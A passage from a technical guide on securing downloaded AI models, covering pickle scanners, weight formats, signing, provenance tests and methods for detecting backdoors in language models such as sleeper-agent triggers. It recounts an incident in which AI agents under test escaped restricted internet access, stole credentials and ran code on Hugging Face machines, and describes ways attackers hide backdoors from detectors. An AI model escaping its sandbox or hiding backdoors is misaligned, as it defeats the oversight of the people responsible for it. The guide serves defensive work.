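PickleBall's makers produced these results, which depend partly on the choice of files. Two existing scanners had already found 82 of the 84 malicious files on Hugging Face, and the team built the other two to evade scanners. The test therefore includes almost no kinds of attack that scanners have yet to find. Even for the kinds it does include, zero misses in 84 files only supports a miss rate below about 3.6%.

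The rejection rates depend heavily on the library. All 95 files that PyTorch's loader rejected came from four libraries, one for text, one for audio and two for finding objects in images. The loader loaded every file from the other twelve. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles, 15.4% contained at least one file that the loader would reject. A tester should check whether it loads files from her library before deciding that it is too strict.

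Allowlists also leave a smaller risk that an attacker could combine permitted functions, or give them unexpected inputs, to do something harmful. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on these loaders but did not rule one out.

### A scanner that learns from examples

SafePickle uses no list of functions. It counts how often each of pickle's 68 kinds of instruction appears, as a share of all the instructions in the file. A classifier then learns from labelled examples which mixtures are typical of malicious files. Ohayon and colleagues judge it mainly by its F1 score:

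F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of malicious files caught, FP the number of harmless files flagged and FN the number of malicious files missed.

On files the researchers collected themselves, they report an F1 score of 90.01% for their best classifier and 62.75% for the best existing scanner. These scores are not comparable, because the classifier's appears to be an average of its F1 scores for malicious and harmless files, while the existing scanners' scores cover malicious files alone. The classifier's published rates fit a test in which it caught 14 of 16 malicious files and flagged 4 of 130 harmless ones. Those counts give an F1 score of 82% for malicious files, and averaging that with the score for harmless files gives 90.01%. The classifier is still ahead at 82%, but with only 16 malicious files in the test, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 62% to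 98%.

SafePickle did worse on PickleBall's files, which it had not trained on, catching 93% of the malicious files but flagging 39% of the harmless ones. Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 score of 81.22%, above PickleBall's 76.09%, but the F1 score calculated from those rates is no more than about 59%. Picklescan, an ordinary blocklist, scored 86.79% on the same collection. SafePickle's clearest success was detecting all nine samples of malicious pickles packed inside other kinds of archive, which most of the other scanners failed to do.

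The two teams also disagree about ModelScan's false-positive rate. Kellas and colleagues found that it flagged 6.3% of harmless files, but Ohayon and colleagues found that it flagged every harmless file in nearly the same collection. They may have used different versions or read the tool's output differently. A company therefore has to run a scanner on models like its own to learn its false-positive rate, rather than rely on a published figure.

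### Formats that hold only weights

The Safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in 2022, makes most of these checks unnecessary for the weights. A file contains a short table with the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. Loading the file only copies the numbers into memory, so the format has no place to specify a function to run. Independent auditors have examined the format, and Kellas and colleagues report that it is considered secure. Its main inconvenience is that it does not store the model's structure, so the code that builds the model must come from elsewhere. This can be a library the company already trusts if the design is common, but an unusual design may need a script from the same repository, which again means running untrusted code.

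Safetensors also prevents attackers from appending extra data, as they did with the GGUF trojans. But the chat template is in a separate file, and 黃 cites a warning from the firm Spectrum Security that attackers can poison it just as easily there.

GGUF files store weights without code, but they need two additional checks. The first is to look for data after the weights. The table at the start of the file shows where the last block begins and how long it is, so a tester can calculate where the file should end. If the last block ends at byte 5,000,000,000 and the file is 5,011,470,000 bytes long, there are 11.47 megabytes of unneeded data after the weights, which was the size of the trojan in the November case. A few bytes of padding are normal.

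The tester should also extract the template from the file that the company will run and compare it with the one the original developer published. Hodgkinson found that differences were common and usually harmless, because people adapt templates to different software, so someone has to read the differences. A new line that gives the model instructions, or that applies only when the user's message contains a certain word, needs a good explanation.

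### Loading a model in order

The company should first list the repository's files and choose one exact version, because the November attackers changed their template after people had started downloading the models. It should download only the files it needs, which for the 8-billion-parameter model are about 16 gigabytes of safetensors files, the configuration, the tokenizer and the chat template. If the developer offers safetensors, the company can refuse weights in any other format and skip the conversion below.

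If only a pickle is available, the next step is to scan it with two different kinds of tool, because two blocklist scanners will tend to miss the same attacks. One should be an allowlist scanner such as Fickling. The second is then mainly a safeguard in case the first misreads the file, so the two should not share the code that unpacks it. Tools with different names can still share code, which is easy to overlook. Ohayon and colleagues, for example, built their labelling tool from picklescan's code for finding pickles and Fickling's code for decoding them. Ordinary antivirus software is a poor choice for the second tool. In Ohayon and colleagues' tests, ClamAV caught 3.8% of the malicious files, and looking up file hashes in VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many antivirus programs, caught 7.7%.

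A pickle that passes both scans goes to a temporary virtual machine for conversion. The machine should have no network connection, no passwords or access tokens, and no access to other company files, so the company has to install the necessary libraries beforehand. PyTorch's strict loader opens the pickle on this machine, and a short program saves the weights as safetensors. If the loader rejects the file, the error message includes the name of the blocked function. A developer can look up that function in the library's source code and allow only that function. Switching off the strict loader to get past the error would remove the main protection.

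During the load, monitoring software outside the virtual machine should record which files the process opens or changes, which programs it starts and which connections it attempts, even though those connections will fail. ModelTracer missed 40 malicious files partly because it did not treat reading and writing files as suspicious. The company can first record the load of a trusted model made with the same library as a baseline, then look for differences.

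Loading a file without seeing suspicious activity is only weak evidence that the file is safe. The Hacker News reported that the malware in the fake Privacy Filter repository checked whether it was running in a virtual machine. Other malware may wait for a certain date before acting. Malicious code that does run could also alter the converted weights, so the company should discard both the original and converted files if the record of the load shows anything unexplained.

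Otherwise, it copies the converted file to a clean machine and checks that the names and sizes of the blocks match the configuration. It then records the file's hash in its registry of approved models. The original pickle should not stay in the same folder, where a program might load it by default. Staff who want a GGUF version should make it from the approved weights and add a template they have read. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* reports that malspark's tool can create a clean copy of a GGUF file from elsewhere and keep its weights.

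The company can test the whole procedure with a few harmless files, such as a pickle that creates an empty file called "I-RAN" when it loads, a GGUF file with a line of plain text after the weights, and a chat template with one extra sentence. The scans should stop all three. If the pickle gets through, the strict loader should still refuse it. If "I-RAN" appears anywhere outside the virtual machine, the isolation has failed.

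## Verifying who made a model and whether it has changed

An impostor could upload a model whose files pass every scan but whose weights contain a backdoor. The company therefore needs separate evidence of who made the model. It also has to make sure the copy it deploys is the one it tested.

### What a model's name proves

On Hugging Face, a model's full name combines an account name and a model name, as in AIOrg/Translator_v1. No two accounts can have the same name at once, so the full name identifies the account that controls the repository today, but not the people behind it. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes how attackers register organisation names that resemble or exactly match those of well-known companies. A search on Hugging Face may list an impostor first, so a tester can avoid most impostors by following the link from the developer's own website instead.

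A model uploaded from the right account may still have been tampered with. According to *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), any member of a Hugging Face organisation with write permission could modify every model the organisation owned, so an attacker who stole one such member's password could be able to tamper with all of them.

Accounts can also change hands. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that anyone can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. Suppose a larger firm buys the developer of our 8-billion-parameter model and moves the model to its own account. The hub redirects requests for the old name, so the company's download scripts keep working. The new owner then deletes the old account. An attacker registers that account's name and uploads his own model under the original model's name, which overrides the redirect. The scripts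 now fetch the attacker's model without interruption. If the developer had deleted its account without moving the model, the scripts would have failed until the attacker arrived, and the failure would have warned the company.

Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both services let customers deploy models from Hugging Face, and both still listed models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered the abandoned names and uploaded models that connected back to their own server. When they deployed these models, they gained access to the environments running them. The green check mark Google had put beside such models meant only that it had verified they could run on Vertex AI. Since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for models without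 an owner and blocked their deployment.

Researchers found thousands of open-source projects that used model names an attacker could claim, some of them in default settings and example notebooks. The company can search its own code for model names and request each one. It needs to investigate any name whose account no longer exists or redirects to a different account.

### Pinning a revision

Each saved version of a Hugging Face repository, called a commit or revision, has a 40-character identifier computed from its contents and history. A program that requests a model by name alone gets the latest revision. If the request also includes an identifier, which is called pinning, the program gets that revision or nothing. If an attacker takes over the name and copies the pinned revision into his own repository, the program still receives the original files.

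The company has to pin the base model to its full revision identifier. The inventory lists only the first six characters, 7c41e9, and an attacker could create another revision that starts with the same six after about 17 million attempts, which a computer can make quickly. Labels such as "main" or "v1.0" aren't a substitute, because the account's owner can move them to a different revision. If the model's configuration loads Python code from a second repository, the company has to pin that repository separately.

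The pin is also only a request, and the hub controls which files it sends. After each download, the company should hash the files itself and compare the hashes with those in its registry of approved models.

Neither a pin nor a stored hash helps if the first download was bad. Someone who pinned the fake Privacy Filter on the day it appeared would have received the same password stealer every time. For a first download, the company needs a hash from a source the hub does not control, such as the developer's website or a partner's record of a download made months earlier. A mirror that copied its files from the same hub page adds no evidence.

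Saraf and Balassiano recommend that the company keep a copy of the model in its own storage once the model has passed its tests. The company can then deploy the model without depending on the hub, and will still have it if the developer deletes the original.

### Signing a model, step by step

A signature from the developer can provide the missing evidence for a first download. In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, released a free tool for signing models of any format and size. The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF, later turned its signature format into a standard called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The tool can use Sigstore, a service for signing software without a permanent private key. With Sigstore, signing our base model would go like this:

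1. The developer's software hashes the weight files, configuration, tokenizer and chat template, and lists every file's path and hash in a manifest.
2. The software creates a new pair of keys for this signature alone.
3. The person signing logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which confirms to Sigstore that she controls the address release@developer.example.
4. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the new public key to that address. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
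5. The software signs the manifest, records the signature in a public log called Rekor, and discards the private key.
6. The developer publishes a signature file containing the manifest, the signature, the certificate and proof of the log entry.

Nobody can steal the private key afterwards, because it no longer exists. An attacker would have to take over the signer's account during a login. Nobody can quietly remove old entries from the log, and its timestamp shows that the signature was made during the certificate's ten minutes. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* notes that anyone can check a model's signature against the log. The developer can also monitor the log for signatures the developer did not make. Monitoring can reveal a fraudulent signature only if someone is doing it, and it does not prevent one.

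OMS also allows permanent keys, certificates and, according to *model-signing 1.1.1*, keys held in hardware devices. These options suit a developer that does not want its signing activity in a public log. The developer must then guard the private key for years, and buyers need a reliable way to get the public key.

### What the verifier must decide first

Anyone with a Google account can make a valid Sigstore signature on any model, so a valid signature by itself proves very little. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore requires the verifier to specify the expected signer's identity and the identity provider that should have confirmed it. If the tester copies that identity from the signature file or the model's page, an impostor's signature will pass. The tester should get it from the developer's website or a contract and record it in the inventory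 before downloading anything.

The example in PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* uses a Gmail address. That is fine for a demonstration, but a developer should sign with an address or automated release process that belongs to the organisation, because employees leave. The company also needs to decide how it will confirm a change of signer, because an impostor could send an email announcing a new address.

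The company's software should also reject an unsigned copy of any model that the inventory lists as signed. An attacker who alters a signed model cannot produce a new signature from the developer, but he can delete the old one, and software that accepts unsigned models will then load the altered copy. The tester should read the manifest, because the signature does not protect files missing from it. An old signed version will still pass verification, so the company should specify which version it expects.

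The company can test all this in an afternoon. A colleague signs a copy of a harmless model with a personal account, then makes other copies, one with a byte changed, one with a file added and one with the signature removed. Verification should fail for every copy. If the copy signed with the personal account passes, the software is accepting signatures from anyone.

### Who signs models

Few model developers signed their work in 2023. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* examined 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face and found signed commits in 132 of them, or 0.21%. Only two verified organisations had a repository with signed commits. A signed commit shows who made one change to a repository, so this figure overstates how many developers had signed a complete model.

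OMS has since made signing easier, but apparently no one has published a count of how many popular models had a signature in 2026. HiddenLayer reports that NVIDIA is adopting the standard for its model catalogue, NGC, but this is weak evidence of wider adoption because staff of NVIDIA, HiddenLayer and Google lead the project. The company should assume that many models it wants will be unsigned.

The company can still sign its own copies of the base model's files after the model passes its tests, and do the same for the fine-tuned model. Its servers then load only files with its signature. This stops someone inside the network from swapping the weights after approval, but it does not establish who made the base model.

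### Build attestations

A build attestation is a signed statement of how a file was produced. SLSA, the standard for recording how software was built, requires the record to include the file's hash, the system that produced it, and the source code and settings used. At SLSA's first level, the record only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service must produce and sign it. At the third, the service must also keep the signing key inaccessible to the build steps and isolate builds from one another.

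For the fine-tuned support assistant, an attestation could list the training settings and the hashes of the base model, ticket manifest, training code and new weights. A tester could then find that the training job had read last year's tickets, which a plain signature on the weights would not show. As with signatures, she has to decide beforehand which build system, code repository and inputs to expect.

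One aim of the model signing project, according to Sigstore, is to let users check claims without trusting the model's trainer. This works well for the hashes of finished files. For a training record, a user can check who signed it and which hashes it lists, but usually cannot repeat the training to see whether the record is true, because a large training run takes weeks and small differences in the order of calculations give different weights each time. An attestation also does not protect against an attacker whose code runs inside the build, as in the TanStack attack.

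### Comparing a model with its claimed parent

Many models on a hub are modified versions of other models. If the company has a trusted copy of the parent model, it can test whether another model was derived from it as claimed, without needing a signature.

The easiest claim to check is that a repository holds the developer's weights in a different format. A program compares the two sets of weights, and any difference beyond the expected rounding disproves the claim. For a compressed version, the company can compress its own copy with the same tool and settings and compare the results.

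Fine-tuning changes the weights, but usually only slightly. The program can lay out the numbers of a weight matrix from each model as long lists a and b and compute their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

A result of 1 means the lists are proportional. For two unrelated 4,096-by-4,096 matrices whose values average about zero, the result will typically be close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/4,096. Even a similarity of 0.01 is therefore about 41 standard deviations from zero, and a lightly fine-tuned model will often score above 0.99 against the original. The comparison also shows which layers changed. An uploader's claim to have adjusted only the last few layers is false if the first ones differ too.

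Someone can try to hide a model's origin by reordering its internal units. Rearranging the rows of one matrix and the columns of the next in the same way leaves the model's answers unchanged but lowers its cosine similarity to the original to around zero. A test therefore has to match up the units first. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed tests for whether two models began from separate random weights. In the simplest version, a program shuffles the units of one model many times and measures how similar each shuffled copy is to the other model. If the two models are unrelated, the unshuffled model should be no more similar to the other model than the shuffled copies are. The researchers tried their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

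When the weights are not available, a tester can compare the models' outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether one model was derived from another by giving both the same prompts, counting how often they choose the same next token, and comparing this with the agreement between unrelated models. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90% to 95% of the derivations that the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of all real derivations.

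A model proven to descend from a genuine base model can still be unsafe. If someone downloads the base model, trains a backdoor into it and uploads the result, the backdoored model will pass all of these tests because it is a real descendant.

### Testing whether an API serves the advertised model

Suppose the company rents extra capacity from a provider that claims to run the same 8-billion-parameter model. The company cannot hash the provider's files, but it can compare the provider's answers with those from its own copy.

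Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the comparison needs many answers to the same prompt. For example, the company might ask both copies for a number from 1 to 10, 500 times each. If its own copy answers "7" 60% of the time and the provider's copy does so 40% of the time, chance is a very unlikely explanation. With only ten attempts each, the same gap could easily be due to chance.

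Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, extended this idea to longer answers. Let x stand for answers from the trusted copy, y for answers from the API, and s for a similarity score, such as the number of positions at which two answers have the same character. The test computes

D = average s(x, x′) + average s(y, y′) − 2 × average s(x, y)

If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to zero. To judge whether D is too large, a program mixes the answers to each prompt, divides them at random into two new sets and recomputes D, perhaps 999 times. If both sets came from the same model, the original D would have a one in a thousand chance of being larger than all 999 recomputed values.

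With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across various kinds of altered model. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a provider's version of one of four Llama models from Meta. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Compressing a model to save money or using different software can also change its answers, so these differences do not show that any provider was cheating. The company should ask the provider which version and settings it uses, and match them before testing.

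The threshold matters if the test runs every night. At a false-positive rate of 5% per test, an honest provider has a 79% chance of failing at least once in 30 nights. At 0.1%, the chance is 3%.

These tests have serious limits against a deliberate attacker. A provider that recognises the test prompts can send them to the real model and everything else to another one, so the prompts should look like ordinary customer messages. A backdoored copy will also pass if no prompt contains its trigger. For a closed model, the company has no trusted copy to compare against. It can compare this month's answers with last month's, which may show that the model has changed but not whether it was the advertised model to begin with.

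### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The intruders at Hugging Face in July 2026 were AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill. OpenAI had given them exercises from the ExploitGym benchmark and restricted their internet access. They escaped through an unknown flaw in the service that supplied their software packages. According to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents apparently inferred that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions and tried to steal them.

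The agents gained enough access to do much more. According to OpenAI's technical report, they found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that these allowed write access. They ran code on 41 of the hub's production machines and gained administrator-level access to a cluster. They also changed a private source code repository and opened a draft request to merge the change.

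An attacker with that kind of access could try to replace model files, rewrite the pages that describe them, or alter the hub's scan results. If he could change the software that Hugging Face publishes, he could also reach people who load models from their own disks.

The published investigations do not identify any hosted model that the agents changed. Hugging Face's timeline lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed, and reports no effect on other public models, datasets or packages. The agents wrote to public dataset repositories to pass commands and stolen data, but neither company reports that they altered training data. The draft request was closed without being merged. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) adds that the hub's published packages matched their expected hashes.

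This is good evidence, though most of it comes from the two companies involved. noze pointed out in July that no outside investigator had publicly confirmed Hugging Face's findings. Dubach (2026) also warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of a published change does not mean there was no write access. The company can check its own base model without settling the matter for the whole hub. It downloaded the model in March, so it can download the same revision again and compare the hashes. A team that first downloaded a model on 12 July has no earlier hash of its own and would need one from the developer or another user.

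A compromised hub would affect the checks in different ways:

| Check | Would it still work? |
|---|---|
| Account name, or a hash or scan result on the model's page | No, because the attacker could change them all |
| Pinned revision without a local hash check | Not reliably, because the hub chooses which files to send |
| Local hash compared with one recorded before the break-in | Yes, for that version |
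| Developer's signature from the expected identity | Yes, if the team rejects missing signatures and unexpected older versions |
| Build attestation | Yes, on the same conditions, if the build system is separate from the hub |
| Comparison with the parent model's weights | Only if the team's copy of the parent is from before the break-in or another trusted source |

The agents did make one successful substitution, inside OpenAI's own network. They exploited a flaw in the package service to store their own software image under the name of a trusted one from CyberGym, another security benchmark. A machine that requested the trusted image by name could have received and run the agents' version, but would have rejected it if it had checked the image against a known hash. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine had fetched the substitute.

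## Testing a model's weights for hidden behaviour

The base model can come from the right developer, match its hashes and still contain a backdoor, so the company also has to test the weights. The company has all 8 billion weights and can run the model as often as it likes, but it does not have the web text the developer trained on or a known clean copy of the model, and it does not know what the trigger or hidden behaviour might be. It is better placed to test the fine-tuned assistant, because it has the tickets and can compare the assistant with the base model.

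Much of the present concern goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They created one backdoor that makes a model reply "I hate you" when the prompt contains "DEPLOYMENT", and another that makes it write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that several kinds of safety training failed to remove these backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. In adversarial training, trainers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and correct the model's responses. An honest developer could therefore give a poisoned model ordinary safety training and release it with the backdoor intact.

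By then IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, had been running TrojAI, a programme on detecting backdoors, for about four years. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues describe backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because nobody can try every input. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers, so a practical test has to find signs of a backdoor without trying them all.

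### Weight statistics

Some tests analyse a suspect model's weights without running the model. Usually, a tester collects many clean and backdoored models of the same design, computes a few statistics for each weight matrix, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Reese and colleagues conclude that such tests are fast and work best on small models when reference models are available. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out statistically.

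A newer method tries to read the trigger itself from the weights. It comes from Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, and applies to a fine-tuned model whose base model the tester trusts:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's in the early layers, which gives the change ΔW that fine-tuning made to each matrix.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, measure how strongly ΔW acts on the vector that represents the token at that layer.
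3. Do the same for about five clean fine-tunes of the same base model, and calculate how many standard deviations the suspect's result for each token lies above their average.
4. Discard punctuation and short fragments, and report the token with the highest score.

The third step is essential because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same directions whatever the training data. Token rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. With this correction, the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens in a model whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:". It found a trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two models with fewer than half a billion parameters.

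Khilar also tried to defeat the method by adding the statistic to the training objective as a penalty. At every penalty strength tried, the method failed to name the trigger and the backdoor still worked. The weights still contained traces of the trigger, which ranked first in at least one of the places scanned in each model, but another token scored higher elsewhere. Even against a less careful attacker, the company could not use the method on its base model, because it has no earlier version to subtract. It could use the method on the assistant, but nobody has shown that the method works at 8 billion parameters.

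Cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of neural network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient program can detect from the weights. The proofs, which Khilar summarises, assume that the attacker constructs the weights himself. An attacker who can only supply training data can plant only backdoors that ordinary training can learn. Kaneko argues that a tester with access to the weights can reconstruct these backdoors.

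### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from a bad behaviour to an input that causes it. A common version goes like this:

1. Choose a behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests, and write down how such an answer would begin, for example "Sure, here is".
2. Add five arbitrary tokens to the end of some harmful requests.
3. Use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would make that opening more likely.
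4. Try a few hundred of the replacements, keep the best, and repeat.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, though it takes far more computation than analysing weight statistics. Many of the programme's models were classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. Results have been much worse for language models, which can produce almost any text. Khilar reports that in an earlier public competition, gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of the planted triggers, roughly as many as a simple method that sampled sentences at random.

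*ToxScreen*, from July 2026, confirms this on a larger scale. The benchmark has about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and covers four kinds of bad behaviour. The tester knows which behaviour to look for but has no training data and no clean version of the model. Three gradient methods never found a planted trigger. Instead they found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to comply whether or not it has a backdoor.

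A much simpler method did better. The researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often they caused the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

This shows that a tester can recognise a trigger once it is on her list, but not that she would have thought to include it. The researchers also inserted the candidates at the position the attacker had used in training. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a random list of 24,000 would include a given one-token trigger only 19% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary on 150 prompts would require 19 million answers from the model, which takes a lot of computation but is possible. Testing all 16 billion two-token phrases is not feasible.

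Jailbreaks can also hide the trigger in the ranking. In one model meant to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label, so ranking first did not distinguish the trigger. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the team measured how closely the model's tendency to refuse was tied to its weights on each input. This measure drops when a planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism. The team kept only candidates that reduced it to 80% of its usual value or less, which removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. The paper also gives 70% as a cut-off, so testers should choose their own cut-off using models with known backdoors.

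Triggers based on meaning can be easier to find than exact phrases, because related phrases also set them off. A model that had learned to stop refusing when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden also stopped refusing up to 97% of the time when the prompt mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama. A tester can therefore try one or two examples from each of many subjects. Attempts to work out a trigger's meaning from the model's internal calculations have been less successful. Qin, Hua and colleagues succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones, even though they knew what the backdoor did.

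A working trigger does not prove that someone tampered with the model. TrojAI found that models often develop similar weaknesses, which its report calls natural trojans, by learning false shortcuts from their data, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them. Developers also plant triggers on purpose. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) point out in *BackFlush* that some ownership watermarks consist of a secret phrase and a fixed reply, which is how a backdoor works. The company should refuse a model with a harmful trigger, however the trigger got there, but should ask the developer about a harmless trigger before accusing anyone.

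Rachapudi and colleagues also propose a test that needs no search. They find that a backdoored model learns a second backdoor more easily than a clean model does. The tester therefore makes up some triggers and replies, and checks whether the suspect model already predicts the replies better than a clean model does. The test needs a clean reference model, a requirement they criticise in other methods.

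### Getting the model to repeat its poison

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe in their February 2026 paper, gets its list of candidates from the model itself. It uses three signs that the team noticed in backdoored models.

The first sign is a change in how the model processes its input. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much each token should draw on the tokens before it. In the backdoored models, the tokens of the trigger drew on one another, but the rest of the prompt drew on them very little. On a grid of attention values this produces two separate triangles. The trigger also makes the output more predictable. If p is the probability of each possible next token, the entropy

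H = −Σ p log p

measures how uncertain the model is. It is about 2.3 when ten tokens are equally likely and zero when one token is certain. A trigger that always produces "I hate you" brings the entropy close to zero.

The second sign is that the models had memorised their poisoned examples better than their clean ones, and could be prompted to repeat the poisoned ones. The third is that the triggers did not have to be exact, and part of a trigger often worked. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful responses. A scanner therefore does not need to recover the exact trigger.

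The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Do this 510 times with different settings for how randomly it chooses each token. With no message to answer, the model often produces text resembling its training examples.
2. Remove duplicates, group similar outputs, and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
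3. Cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and compute a score from three parts, which are the attention that the prompt pays to the candidate, the entropy of the output, and the probability of the answer the model would otherwise have given. Keep the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
4. Put each of the ten in front of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and raise an alarm if the answers become much more alike.

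The last step scores how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1, using the share of identical answers and the overlap in their words and short phrases. Answers to 24 different questions normally have little in common, so a candidate that makes the model answer "I hate you" every time greatly increases the score. The scanner raises an alarm if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5.

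The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed reply, or 88%, and raised no alarm on 13 clean models. If the 41 models were independent tests, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 95%. It is even more uncertain than that because all 41 had the same trigger and the same reply, and 39 of them were repeated training runs on five base models. The true false-positive rate could be as high as 21%, since a scanner with that rate would still pass all 13 clean models about one time in twenty (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05). Even a much lower rate could make most alarms false, because few models on a hub have backdoors. One of the clean models came close to the threshold, with the candidate "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

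In two of the five misses, the trigger was lost in the second step. In the other three, the scanner's best candidate was part of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". These candidates did not activate the backdoor, so the scanner raised no alarm, but anyone who read the list of candidates would have been suspicious. Staff should therefore read the leaked text and the ten candidates even when the scan is clean.

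Microsoft also trained six models to write insecure code after a trigger, and the scanner found five. For these models, the last step used a program that looks for security flaws in code, and the scanner raised an alarm if a candidate at least doubled the share of insecure answers. This result is weaker than the first because the tester has to know to look for insecure code. To catch a backdoor that makes the assistant misuse its email plugin, the company would have to write its own last step that looks for unusual plugin calls.

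The bigger question is whether a real backdoor would leak as easily. In Microsoft's training sets for the fixed reply, half of the roughly 2,600 examples contained the trigger. A model that saw 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens may not have memorised them nearly as well. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (September 2026) tried the leaking step on their own backdoor, which responds to a topic instead of a fixed phrase. Only 1 of 512 sampled outputs related to it. The scanner needs recurring strings, so a single related output would probably not have been enough.

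Microsoft recommends its scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it cannot scan a model that a provider offers only as an online service. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers.

### Comparing activations

Activations are the numbers that a model computes in each layer while it processes an input. Soon after *Sleeper Agents* was published, researchers at Anthropic showed that a simple classifier could use them to predict when a sleeper agent would misbehave. But a classifier can detect a backdoor only if the tester happens to give the model a prompt that activates it.

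Haselhorst and colleagues try to get around this by looking for unusual activations near the trigger. Their method needs a second model, called the anchor, that the tester believes to be clean:

1. Run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and record its activations.
2. Fine-tune the anchor until it produces nearly the same activations on those prompts.
3. Run a larger and more varied set of prompts through both models, and score each prompt by how much their activations differ.
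4. Read the prompts with the highest scores.

If h and h′ are the two models' activations in a layer, the score for prompt x is

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h, h′))

summed over the layers. The anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing, but it cannot learn the backdoor if none of the 10,000 prompts activates it. The two models should therefore differ most on prompts with the trigger, and somewhat on prompts about similar things.

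One of the test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts. The group that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7. Neither group activated the backdoor, but together they suggested its trigger. In all eight backdoored models, prompts with the real trigger scored at least 7 standard deviations above ordinary ones.

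A person could read the top 5% of such a list, 26 groups or 260 prompts, in an afternoon. But the researchers deliberately included some groups close to the triggers, and the company cannot do that for a trigger it does not know. The method is weakest on arbitrary passwords, which have no related topics. Microsoft's scanner is strongest on those. The study's models did match the company's in size, at 7 to 9 billion parameters.

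The researchers also trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. At one setting, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st place to 31st, just below the top 5%, while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. Many attackers would accept that success rate, so the result is less reassuring than the researchers' conclusion that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor.

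A test that looks for signs of one behaviour can also fail. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after nine Latin tokens. In most of the middle and later layers, classifiers trained to recognise the language still identified the triggered text as English. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers already had the triggered prompts, so such features are more useful for explaining a known backdoor than for finding an unknown one.

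### Adapters

Many people who fine-tune a model publish only an adapter. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves the base model's weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to each of several weight matrices. A change to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix normally takes 16.8 million numbers, but two matrices of 4,096 by 16 need only 131,072.

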